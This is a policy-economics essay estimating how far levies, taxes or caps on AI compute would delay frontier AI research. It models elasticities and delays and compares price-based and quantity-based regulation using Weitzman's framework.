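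A company that pays a premium for extra chips must value them at more than the price in its older contracts, so the chips under those contracts would still be well worth using after a 10 percent tax. But some of the short-term compute went to customers rather than research, and Anthropic's description does not give the size of the premium.

American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese developers can buy, so these developers faced a limit on quantity rather than a higher price. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices and costs, found that American companies' models cost 63 times as much to train as Chinese ones. The two groups' costs per unit of computing did not differ significantly, so the study attributes the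 gap to better model design in China.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real, and a company's accounts do not show the cost of chips it could not buy. But if the study is right, Chinese developers learned to do more with each chip. Developers facing a levy would have a reason to do the same. If they did, their progress would slow by less than would be expected from the fall in compute.

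### How customers respond to higher prices

A developer that can raise its prices can pass a levy on to customers without cutting its research budget, so the effect on research depends partly on how customers respond to higher prices. Most of the evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a service through which businesses buy models from many developers. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen about a thousandfold, and that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones.

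Gan cites short-run price elasticities of just above 1 from Demirer's work. These come from comparing companies that sell the same open-source model, so they partly measure customers switching to a cheaper seller. If all sellers raised prices together, customers would cut back less. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, also concludes that overall demand responds weakly to price. Businesses pay high prices for important work, while hobbyists and automated pipelines move to cheaper models. But very cheap models appear to have led people to use AI for many more tasks, so demand may respond more strongly over several years.

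*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined whether customers use fewer tokens per request when prices rise. Depending on the method, the estimated response to a 1 percent price rise ranged from a 0.12 percent fall in tokens per request to a 0.19 percent increase, so the study could not determine the direction of the effect. Tokens per request still rose quickly for coding agents, which write software with little supervision, from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality was falling.

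Suppose developers passed a 3 percent token tax on to customers in full and overall demand had an elasticity of 0.5. Customers would buy 1.5 percent fewer tokens, and developers' revenue after tax would fall by 1.5 percent, rather than the 3 percent they would lose by paying the tax themselves. Competition could prevent them from passing it on. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and contract discounts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan. A tax on every developer would be easier to pass on than a tax on only some.

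### What developers can afford

Anthropic could pay a levy for years without cutting research. At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The developer in the running example spends $40 billion a year on compute, so a 10 percent levy would cost it $4 billion a year, less than 3 percent of Anthropic's $146.6 billion. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers have even less need to economize, since their parent companies make large profits from advertising.

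Developers also expect very large returns from research. Anthropic told investors that its business will lose to rivals unless its AI can help to build better AI, according to Mowshowitz. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. A company that believes this and thinks a rival could get there first will drop few experiments if they cost 7 percent more. Even if every developer paid the same levy, one that cut back alone would lose ground to the others.

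OpenAI has less room to absorb higher costs. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Outside money therefore had to cover about 60 percent of its costs. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. A 10 percent levy on those payments would have added about $1.7 billion, or 8 percent, to the operating loss. Confident investors would probably have covered that, but nervous ones might have asked for spending cuts.

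Anthropic pays for more of its research from revenue, so a levy would reduce its profit immediately. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, and a 10 percent levy on that quarter's compute would have cost about $1 billion. Its revenue is also insecure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the first half's revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many can leave at short notice. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

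Those commitments would probably weaken Anthropic's response to a levy while its revenue is growing and strengthen it if revenue stalled. Anthropic must pay for much of the compute whether or not it uses it, so it has no reason to leave chips idle while revenue is growing. If revenue stalled, it could not cancel the contracts and would have to spend less on staff and on compute it had not yet ordered, and a levy would deepen those cuts. In 2022, the American companies with the least access to finance cut research by much more than the rise in its price could explain, and a developer that lost its investors' confidence could do the same.

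### Three elasticities to use

This evidence supports a low elasticity of 0.1, a middle one of 0.3 and a high one of 1, replacing the placeholder of 0.5.

The low figure is close to the direct estimate for large, research-heavy firms. It also fits Anthropic's decision to pay a premium for compute and Amazon's decision to pay more for memory without changing what it bought. It is the right figure to use if money stays plentiful and developers are racing each other.

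The middle figure suits a lasting levy in more ordinary conditions. It is the estimate by Appelt and colleagues for large firms as a group, and it is a little below the figure obtained by applying Goolsbee's correction for pay to 0.5.

An elasticity of 1, the high case from the studies of tax credits, is plausible if developers believe a levy is permanent or if investors become less willing to cover developers' losses. An elasticity of almost 1 is consistent with the comparison between Amazon and Alphabet.

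The table applies each elasticity to a 10 percent levy, which raises the user cost by 7 percent if it falls on research compute alone. The column for a levy on all chips assumes that the supply elasticity is 0.25 and that all buyers respond as the developer does.

| Case | Cost elasticity | Fall in research, levy on research compute only | Fall in research, levy on all chips while supply is tight |
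|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| High | 1 | 7% | 1.8% |

While chips are scarce, the choice of elasticity matters much less for a levy on all chips than for one on research compute. If buyers are sensitive to price, sellers absorb most of the levy. If buyers are not, they pay most of it but barely cut their purchases. As chip makers add capacity, the figures in the last column will rise towards those for a levy on research compute.

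## How much delay a given cut in research compute buys

A 20 percent cut in research compute would probably delay an AI system due in 18 months by between one and two months. The delay would be 4.5 months if progress also slowed by 20 percent, but the pace of research changes by a smaller percentage than compute does, partly because many experiments test similar ideas. Frontier developers' compute is also growing so fast that a developer held 20 percent below its planned level reaches that level only about two months later than planned.

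### Gan's model of research pace

The running example already borrows its square-root rule from Gan, whose model also includes the growth of compute. It covers the period from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering to the point at which AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan takes these milestones from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the period would last 18 months at full speed. The pace of progress at any moment is

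$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here *F* is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent *ε* is one half, so a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace. *φ(F)* is how productive research is with a model of capability *F*. Gan assumes it rises tenfold over the period, because better models do better research.

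The delay depends on the developer's research capacity, $(xK)^{1/2}$. Compute quadruples every year, so capacity doubles every year. Reaching a given level of capability takes a fixed total of accumulated capacity, no matter when the developer accumulates it. If the unit is the capacity accumulated in the first year at full speed, a developer at full speed has accumulated $2^{t/12} - 1$ after *t* months, or 1.83 at month 18.

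A lasting cut multiplies capacity by a constant *m* at every date. With a 20 percent cut, *m* is the square root of 0.8, or 0.894. The developer reaches the endpoint when its smaller total also comes to 1.83, which happens at month

$$t = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{m}\right)$$

For the 20 percent cut, 1.83 / 0.894 = 2.04 and 12 × log₂(3.04) = 19.3 months, so the endpoint arrives about 1.3 months late. Gan calculates that halving research would delay it by 4.1 months. The formula gives the other delays in this table.

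| Lasting cut in research compute | Fall in pace at the start | Delay to the endpoint (months) | Time for compute to grow back (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 11% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 23% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 29% | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 45% | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 85% | 61% | 12.2 | 16.4 |

A three-month delay therefore requires a cut of about 40 percent, and a 12-month delay requires about 85 percent. These cuts are relative to the compute the developer would otherwise have used at the same date. A developer under a 20 percent cut still uses more compute each month than the month before.

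The last column is an upper limit on the delay for any exponent. At every date, a developer with half its planned compute has the amount it would have had six months earlier. If it did nothing for six months and then followed the full-speed path, it would finish six months late. Because it works during those six months, it finishes sooner.

In the running example, the developer spends $20 billion a year on compute for capability research, so a 20 percent cut removes $4 billion a year and delays the endpoint by between five and six weeks. With the middle elasticity of 0.3, a 10 percent levy on research compute cuts research by 2.1 percent and delays the endpoint by about four days. With the high elasticity of 1, the levy cuts research by 7 percent and delays the endpoint by 12 days.

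Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project consider a much larger cut in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose limiting capability research to 15 percent of a developer's compute from January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing burst of AI progress by about a year. The developer in their example starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research, so the limit would be a cut of about 77 percent. Gan's formula gives nine months for a cut of that size. The two estimates are close, but they are not independent, because Gan's 18-month timeline also comes from the AI Futures Project.

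### Which assumptions matter

Once the length of the full-speed period is fixed, these delays don't depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, which is the most speculative part of the model. A slower developer gets help from better models later, but reaching each level of capability still takes the same accumulated capacity. The delays also don't depend on whether research gets harder as it advances. It may well be getting harder, since Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while its index of frontier capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024.

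The delay depends more on how fast compute grows. Gan treats doubling every six months, a rate based on Anthropic, as a fast case. If compute tripled each year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's spending, a 20 percent cut would cause a delay of 1.4 months and a 50 percent cut a delay of 4.6 months. If compute doubled each year, the delays would be 1.6 and 5.4 months.

The levy's starting date matters about as much. AI has not yet fully automated software engineering, so a levy that began next year would probably start before Gan's 18 months do. If it began a year before them, and the same rule for research pace held in that year, the 20 percent cut would delay the endpoint by 1.6 months and the 50 percent cut by 5.1 months.

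These changes are modest beside the tenfold uncertainty about how far developers would cut their compute in response to a levy.

### Replacing compute with researchers

The exponent depends on how easily a developer can replace lost compute with something else, mostly its researchers' time. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and write more efficient code. If those methods work well, the exponent is low and a cut causes little delay. If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, the exponent is closer to 1.

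Gan assumes a value of one half, but there is little direct evidence to test this. Some evidence comes from the opposite case, where researchers' work speeds up but compute does not increase. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI tools make engineering at frontier developers 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall progress only about 1.15 times. If progress depends on engineering work raised to some power, that power is about 0.3, because 1.6 to the power 0.3 is about 1.15. If doubling every input would double the pace, the other inputs, of which compute is the largest, share an exponent of about 0.7.

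That calculation relies on one person's estimates, and engineering is only part of what researchers do. Other evidence also suggests that progress increases much less than the amount of work done. Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, but far short of eight times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

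An exponent of 0.3 or 0.8 would change the results as follows.

| Exponent | Delay from a 20% cut | Delay from a 50% cut | Cut needed for a 3-month delay | Cut needed for a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 months | 2.9 months | 51% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 months | 4.1 months | 40% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 months | 5.1 months | 34% | 79% |

Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.8 less than doubles the delay. With a higher exponent, a cut slows research more at first, but growth in compute also speeds up later research more, including for the slowed developer. Even at the highest exponent, a year's delay requires a cut of more than three quarters.

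The exponent on compute will probably rise as AI does more of the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that better AI lets a country with more compute run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. The same applies to a company. Suppose research pace depends on compute for experiments with an exponent of 0.5 and on researchers' work with an exponent of 0.3. While people do the research, a cut in compute affects only the experiments. Once AI does all of it, the cut also reduces the number of AI researchers the company can run, so the exponent on compute becomes 0.8.

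Researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on OpenAI's latest figures. At that rate, one person would use more than $8 million worth a year. A levy on compute would raise the cost of this work but not the salary of a human assistant.

### Better methods

Developers also progress by getting more from the same chips. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much of this progress came from better training data and how much from better models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text. The models reached the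 same performance with 12 times less compute when trained on newer data, and with 3.7 times less when built with newer recipes.

If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, while training compute grew fivefold a year. On these figures, better methods account for a little over a quarter of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale. The share at the frontier could be higher, because the test used only public methods and very small training runs, and left out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and improve from feedback.

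Improvements that other people publish would shorten the delay from a cut, since a developer gets them whatever it spends. If public methods kept improving at that rate, and helped research as much as the equivalent extra chips would, a 20 percent cut would delay the endpoint by 1.0 month instead of 1.3, and a 50 percent cut by 3.3 months instead of 4.1. felipecalerof similarly argues that limits on each company's research may not be enough because ideas spread between companies.

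But a developer cannot rely on new methods alone, because finding them often takes large amounts of compute. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That method would not have worked usefully with a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system, no matter how many experiments the company had run.

### How fast research is moving now

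METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

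The evidence that would help most in estimating the exponent is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so if compute is the bottleneck, Anthropic's staff know this but the public does not.

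The doubling may also have come from the training method behind reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same method then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Neither explanation rules out the other, and the METR team saw data that nostalgebraist did not.

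OpenAI's November figures, which follow up its September post, show quick but uneven progress. Its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, Udinmwen reports. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about 75 percent of the harder tasks, which involve writing the code that runs models for users. These results make it unlikely that Gan's 18-month period has begun. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so METR's own tests may soon be less help in dating the start of that period.

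If METR is right, the period might be shorter than 18 months when it comes. If it lasts nine months and the other assumptions are unchanged, a 20 percent cut in research compute would delay development by 0.8 months and a 50 percent cut by 2.7 months. These delays are shorter than those for an 18-month period but take up a larger share of it, 9 percent instead of 7 for the 20 percent cut.

### Overhang, and what a temporary cut gives back

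All these delays apply only if the cut lasts until the endpoint. If a government repealed the levy early, the overhang of chips and methods would let the developer recover part of the lost time.

Gan's model includes the overhang in chips but not in methods. If a developer stopped all capability research for the first six months and then resumed with its usual share of compute, it would restart six months behind but with twice as much compute as it had when it stopped. By the endpoint it would be only 2.4 months behind.

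felipecalerof argues that the timing of the slowdown matters more than the total delay. Preparation is most useful during what the essay calls a critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study it but not yet dangerous. A pause that ends before the window opens could leave less time inside it, because the developer passes through while catching up.

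In the model, capability at full speed takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 2.9 more to reach the endpoint, because compute and AI's help both grow. If we treat the upper half of the range as the critical window, different slowdowns have these effects.

| Change to capability research | Delay to the endpoint (months) | Time in the upper half (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.9 |
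| Stopped for the first six months | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Compute halved for the first six months | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Compute halved throughout | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Compute halved from the halfway point onwards | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Stopped for six months at the halfway point | 5.2 | 8.1 |

The early pause delays the endpoint but shortens the upper half by almost two weeks, as felipecalerof predicted. Halving compute throughout adds only about 11 days to the upper half, since most of the delay comes earlier. Halving it only from the halfway point adds about a month to the upper half, with a quarter as much total delay. A government that wanted time to study the most capable systems would do better to act late, if it could recognise the right moment. felipecalerof doubts that anyone could, so he prefers restrictions that officials can tighten or relax as evidence comes in.

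These results depend on how the model divides up capability, which is arbitrary. They also leave out methods that researchers would discover during a pause, which would make the catch-up faster.

OpenAI's recent history may show what a catch-up looks like. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss barely fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that it has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025.

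The commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power at once. A slowdown imposed by a tax could end in a similar catch-up. If gw is right, the sevenfold figure overstates how much faster research has become, because it compares a period of catching up with a stalled one. gw does not claim to be certain, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

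While they wait, developers can also improve their models through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that developers under a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. A levy on all research compute would make both more expensive, so it should leave a smaller overhang than a limit on pretraining alone.

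A long slowdown might build up less overhang than a short one. felipecalerof notes that chips improve partly because manufacturers make so many of them, which lets them learn from experience and spread their costs. If slower AI progress reduced demand for several years, chips would improve more slowly. But while chips are scarce, demand could fall a lot before manufacturers sold fewer of them, and felipecalerof is not confident about the size of either effect.

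A levy could cause as much delay by slowing the growth of a developer's compute as by cutting the compute it uses for research. If the developer's compute doubled every seven months instead of every six and nothing else changed, the endpoint would arrive a month late, almost as late as with a lasting 20 percent cut. A levy on research compute alone is unlikely to slow growth this way, because developers would still buy chips to serve customers. A levy on all chips might, if it lasted long enough for manufacturers to build fewer factories.

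## How large a levy would have to be, and when a fixed limit works better

To delay an AI system due in 18 months by three months, a levy would have to raise the cost of research by 67 percent at the high elasticity of 1, and by about 450 percent at the middle elasticity of 0.3. Representative Casar's token tax would charge 2 or 3 percent. Levies large enough to meaningfully slow research are hard to set, and their effects are hard to predict. The AI Futures Project and felipecalerof have both designed slowdowns in some detail, and both rely mainly on fixed limits instead.

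### The rate needed for a given delay

For a small levy, it is accurate enough to multiply the rise in cost by the elasticity. That shortcut fails for a large one, because with an elasticity of 1 it would imply that a 100 percent levy ends research altogether. If the elasticity *e* stays the same however high the cost goes, a levy at rate *t* leaves

$$(1+t)^{-e}$$

of the research that would otherwise have happened, where *t* = 1 means 100 percent. With an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent levy leaves half. The same formula gives the levy needed for a particular cut. Halving research with an elasticity of 0.5 means raising its cost by a factor of 2 to the power 1/0.5, which is 4, so the levy must be 300 percent.

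Combining this formula with Gan's for the delay gives the rates below.

| Delay to the endpoint | Cut in research compute | Levy if *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 | *e* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16% | 80% | 42% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| 3 months | 40% | 450% | 180% | 67% | 29% | 14% |
| 4.1 months | 50% | 910% | 300% | 100% | 41% | 19% |
| 12 months | 85% | 51,000% | 4,100% | 550% | 155% | 60% |

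The table treats compute as the whole cost of research. If compute is 70 percent of the cost, as in the running example, each rate has to be about 1.4 times as high. Halving research with an elasticity of 1 then requires a levy of 143 percent. With the low elasticity of 0.1, even a one-month delay requires about 480 percent.

The two right-hand columns apply to small companies that are short of cash. A government that relied on the British elasticity estimate of about 4 would expect a 19 percent levy to halve frontier research. If the true elasticity were 0.3, that levy would cut research by 5 percent and delay the endpoint by about nine days.

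None of the evidence covers cost changes anywhere near this large. The American credit, the 2022 deduction rule and higher memory prices each changed costs by about 15 percent at most, and nobody has observed a large company's research costs doubling, let alone rising tenfold.

The largest figures in the table are almost certainly too high, because no developer could pay them. The developer in the running example spends $22 billion a year on research compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a 300 percent levy, it would buy $11 billion of compute and pay $33 billion in levy, doubling its bill to $44 billion. With a 4,100 percent levy, the bill would be about $143 billion, roughly twice the revenue estimated earlier for a developer of this size. Investors would stop covering the difference long before that. A developer with a fixed research budget has an elasticity of 1, because whatever it pays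 in levy it cannot spend on compute. So if the developer can't raise more money, a levy of about 100 percent would halve its research and one of about 550 percent would cause a year's delay, whatever its elasticity was for small changes.

Some companies would exhaust their budgets sooner than others. Google and Meta could keep paying a levy from their advertising profits after OpenAI had started cutting experiments. A very large levy might therefore concentrate frontier research in the richest companies before it slowed frontier progress much.

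### Why a constant rate does not slow growth

A constant levy lowers research compute by the same percentage every month, but compute still doubles every six months from the lower starting point. With an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent levy keeps a developer's research compute six months behind its planned path. felipecalerof points out that developers' willingness to pay for compute rises over time. Research therefore keeps growing, which releases some of the overhang but also weakens the levy's effect.

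The levy has to keep rising to slow the growth rate of research compute. Suppose a government wanted research compute to double every 12 months instead of every six. Compute would then double each year rather than quadruple, so the levy would have to halve the ratio of actual to planned compute every year. With an elasticity of 1, the cost of compute including the levy must double every year. With an elasticity of 0.5 it must quadruple, and with 0.3 it must rise tenfold.

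| Elasticity | Levy after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 300% | 700% |
| 0.5 | 300% | 1,500% | 6,300% |
| 0.3 | 910% | 10,000% | 102,000% |

If the levy began rising at the start of Gan's 18-month period, it would delay the endpoint by 4.5 months, only slightly more than the 4.1 months from halving research compute on the first day. But the developer would spend 4.2 months in the upper half of the capability range instead of 3.3, because an escalating levy is mild early and severe late. That would give people more time to study the most capable systems.

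The drawback of announcing next year's rate in advance is that developers will try to do next year's research now. The AI Futures Project expects something similar before a pause, when companies might generate training data to use later. Bringing experiments forward would speed up progress in the first months of the scheme.

No bill in Congress has a schedule like this. The rates of Casar's tax can rise, but only with unemployment. If the tax lowered the incentive to do research as much as a 3 percent rise in cost, it would delay the endpoint by five days at most. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But even a 50 percent tax on electricity would add about 5 percent to the cost of compute. A 25 percent tariff on chips would add 12.5 percent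 to that cost if buyers paid all of it, which would delay the endpoint by about six days with an elasticity of 0.3 and three weeks with an elasticity of 1.

Only Senator Sanders's stock levy, which could double the cost of research paid for by selling new shares, reaches the rates in the first table. If a developer funded all its research that way, the delay would be 1.2 months with an elasticity of 0.3 and 4.1 months with an elasticity of 1.

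### Setting a price or setting a quantity

A government can set the price of research and let developers choose how much to do, or it can set the amount directly. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared the two approaches. If the government knew everything, they would be equivalent, because for every limit there is a price at which firms would choose the same amount. The choice between them matters only because the government doesn't know firms' costs.

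Under a 100 percent levy on research compute, a developer will drop only experiments worth less than twice their pre-levy cost, but the government does not know how many that is. If it instead limits compute to half of what was planned, it knows how much research will happen but not how valuable the lost experiments are. The most valuable experiment lost under that limit is worth about twice its cost if the elasticity is 1, and about ten times its cost if the elasticity is 0.3.

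The table gives the delay in months from several levies and from that limit.

| Measure | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% levy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 100% levy | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 300% levy | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| Limit at half of planned research compute | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Suppose officials want a delay of about four months. If they believe the elasticity is 1, they set a levy of 100 percent, but if it is really 0.1, the delay is only 12 days. If they believe it is 0.3, they set a levy of about 910 percent, and if it is really 1, research falls by 90 percent and the delay is 15 months. A fixed limit that halves compute could cause a delay of 2.9 to 5.1 months, depending on how far researchers can make up for lost chips, which is a much smaller range than the levy's.

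Getting the delay wrong is not always a disaster, however, and Weitzman's result depends on how much it matters. Weitzman expressed the advantage of a price over a quantity as

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(C'')^2}\,\left(C'' + B''\right)$$

Here σ² measures how uncertain the government is about firms' costs. *C″* is how quickly the cost of supplying one more unit rises, and *B″*, which is negative, is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. For AI, a unit is a unit of research that a developer gives up. A price is better than a fixed limit when Δ is positive, which happens when the cost of one more unit rises faster than its benefit falls. Greater uncertainty alone does not favour either a price or a limit, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one.

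A fixed quantity works much better than a price when falling slightly short would be disastrous. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight and waiting to see how many airlines respond would be efficient in a narrow sense, but it could leave the rescue with too few aircraft. A price works better when each extra unit cut does about the same amount of good, because the government can set the price at that value and let firms find the cheapest cuts.

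felipecalerof applies this to AI by recommending caps for dangers that jump at some level of capability, such as loss of control or catastrophic misuse, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses. The argument for caps is less decisive than it looks. If there is a dangerous threshold but nobody knows where it lies, each further step of research adds some chance of crossing it, and the expected harm can be quite smooth even though the real harm is not. A cap protects against a threshold only if officials have some idea of where to put it.

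A better argument for a fixed limit comes from a footnote in Weitzman, which shows that a limit does better relative to a price when it is less certain how strongly firms respond to a price. If elasticities of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 were equally likely, the formula in that footnote would give the curvature of benefits about 1.7 times as much weight. A limit would then be better whenever benefits curved more than about 0.6 times as much as costs, instead of only when they curved more than costs. This understates the problem, because Weitzman assumes that officials know, on average, what the last unit of the target costs firms. Officials taxing AI research would be starting from no levy and guessing that cost at a distant point.

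Prices have an advantage when many firms have different costs, because a single price makes the firms that can cut most cheaply do most of the cutting. Weitzman shows that this advantage grows with the number of firms and shrinks as their costs become more alike. The five or so leading frontier developers buy similar chips for similar experiments. If the correlation between their costs were 0.8, having five developers instead of one would reduce the weight on benefits by only 16 percent. felipecalerof also notes that a tax could let the wrong developers continue. Those most willing to pay would keep going, and if they are also the closest to automating their own research, they may be the most dangerous.

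In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a post from the GPT-4 period, thezvi observes that tax authorities act far more slowly than a dangerous AI system might. By the time anyone noticed an unpaid tax, it could be too late. A limit also needs monitoring, but an auditor can stop a run that would exceed it before the run finishes.

### A cap with a rising tax beneath it

Weitzman compared only single prices and single quantities because they are simple and familiar, but noted that there was no good theoretical reason to consider only these. A proposal by felipecalerof combines a price with a quantity limit. Each company would face a hard cap on the compute it could use for research in a year. Below the cap, it would pay a tax whose rate would rise with the amount of compute it used, and small companies would be below the threshold at which the tax starts. A separate cap on individual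 training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model.

The threshold lets a government discourage research while taking less money. If a 100 percent levy applied only to research compute above $11 billion a year, and the elasticity were 0.3, the developer in the running example would cut its research compute from $22 billion to about $17.9 billion, the same as under a flat 100 percent levy. But it would pay $6.9 billion in levy instead of $17.9 billion. With an elasticity of 1, it would cut its research compute to $11 billion and pay no levy.

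A progressive tax can also slow growth without anyone changing the rates, because a growing developer moves into higher brackets. Suppose the cost of the next hour of compute, including the tax, doubled each time the developer's research compute doubled. Compute that would otherwise double every six months would then double every 12 months with an elasticity of 1, every 7.8 months with 0.3, and every 6.6 months with 0.1. Setting this schedule therefore takes less guesswork than setting a levy that must rise by a fixed amount every year. How much it slows research still depends on the elasticity, but the hard cap above the schedule limits the error from misjudging it.

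A cap can delay development without cutting anything on the first day. If a government froze a developer's research compute at its level at the start of Gan's 18 months, the developer would fall further behind its plan each month and reach the endpoint almost 14 months late. That is a longer delay than from cutting compute by 85 percent immediately and letting it grow from there. The developer would spend 7.6 months in the upper half of the capability range instead of 3.8. With an elasticity of 1, a levy would have to make the cost of research quadruple every year to produce the same freeze.

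That calculation counts only compute. Better methods let a developer do more with each calculation, so a cap on the number of calculations loosens every year. In Patel and Han's small-scale tests, efficiency improved almost twofold a year. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, makes the related objection that if a model becomes twice as efficient, a tax on calculations halves for the same customer work. The paper aims to tax the work that AI takes over from people. For slowing research, felipecalerof prefers to count calculations, including those in failed runs, because spending and chip-hours are easier to manipulate.

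Developers could earn a higher cap by submitting an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage the risks of faster progress. The incentive could be strong. If the cap halved research and the elasticity were 0.3, another unit of compute would be worth about ten times its price to the developer, which would gladly pay for the safety work needed to get it. But the developer would also have a strong reason to press for approval, and officials would have to judge arguments that it understood far better than they did.

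*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) supports the hard limit in this design but not the progressive tax. It studies a regulator who does not know what a developer will learn about the harms and benefits of its technology as it works. The rule with the best guaranteed result is to leave additional research untaxed up to a hard quota, because an untaxed developer responds most fully to what it learns. The case against the tax is weaker, or disappears, if developers in a race ignore bad news about harms that would fall on other people, which is the situation felipecalerof worries about.

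felipecalerof rejects one familiar alternative, a market in permits like the one for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but a calculation in a frontier laboratory is not interchangeable with one at a start-up. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* gives this some theoretical support. When the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, fixed quantities can work better than tradable ones, even if officials set exchange rates between the goods to reflect their different benefits.

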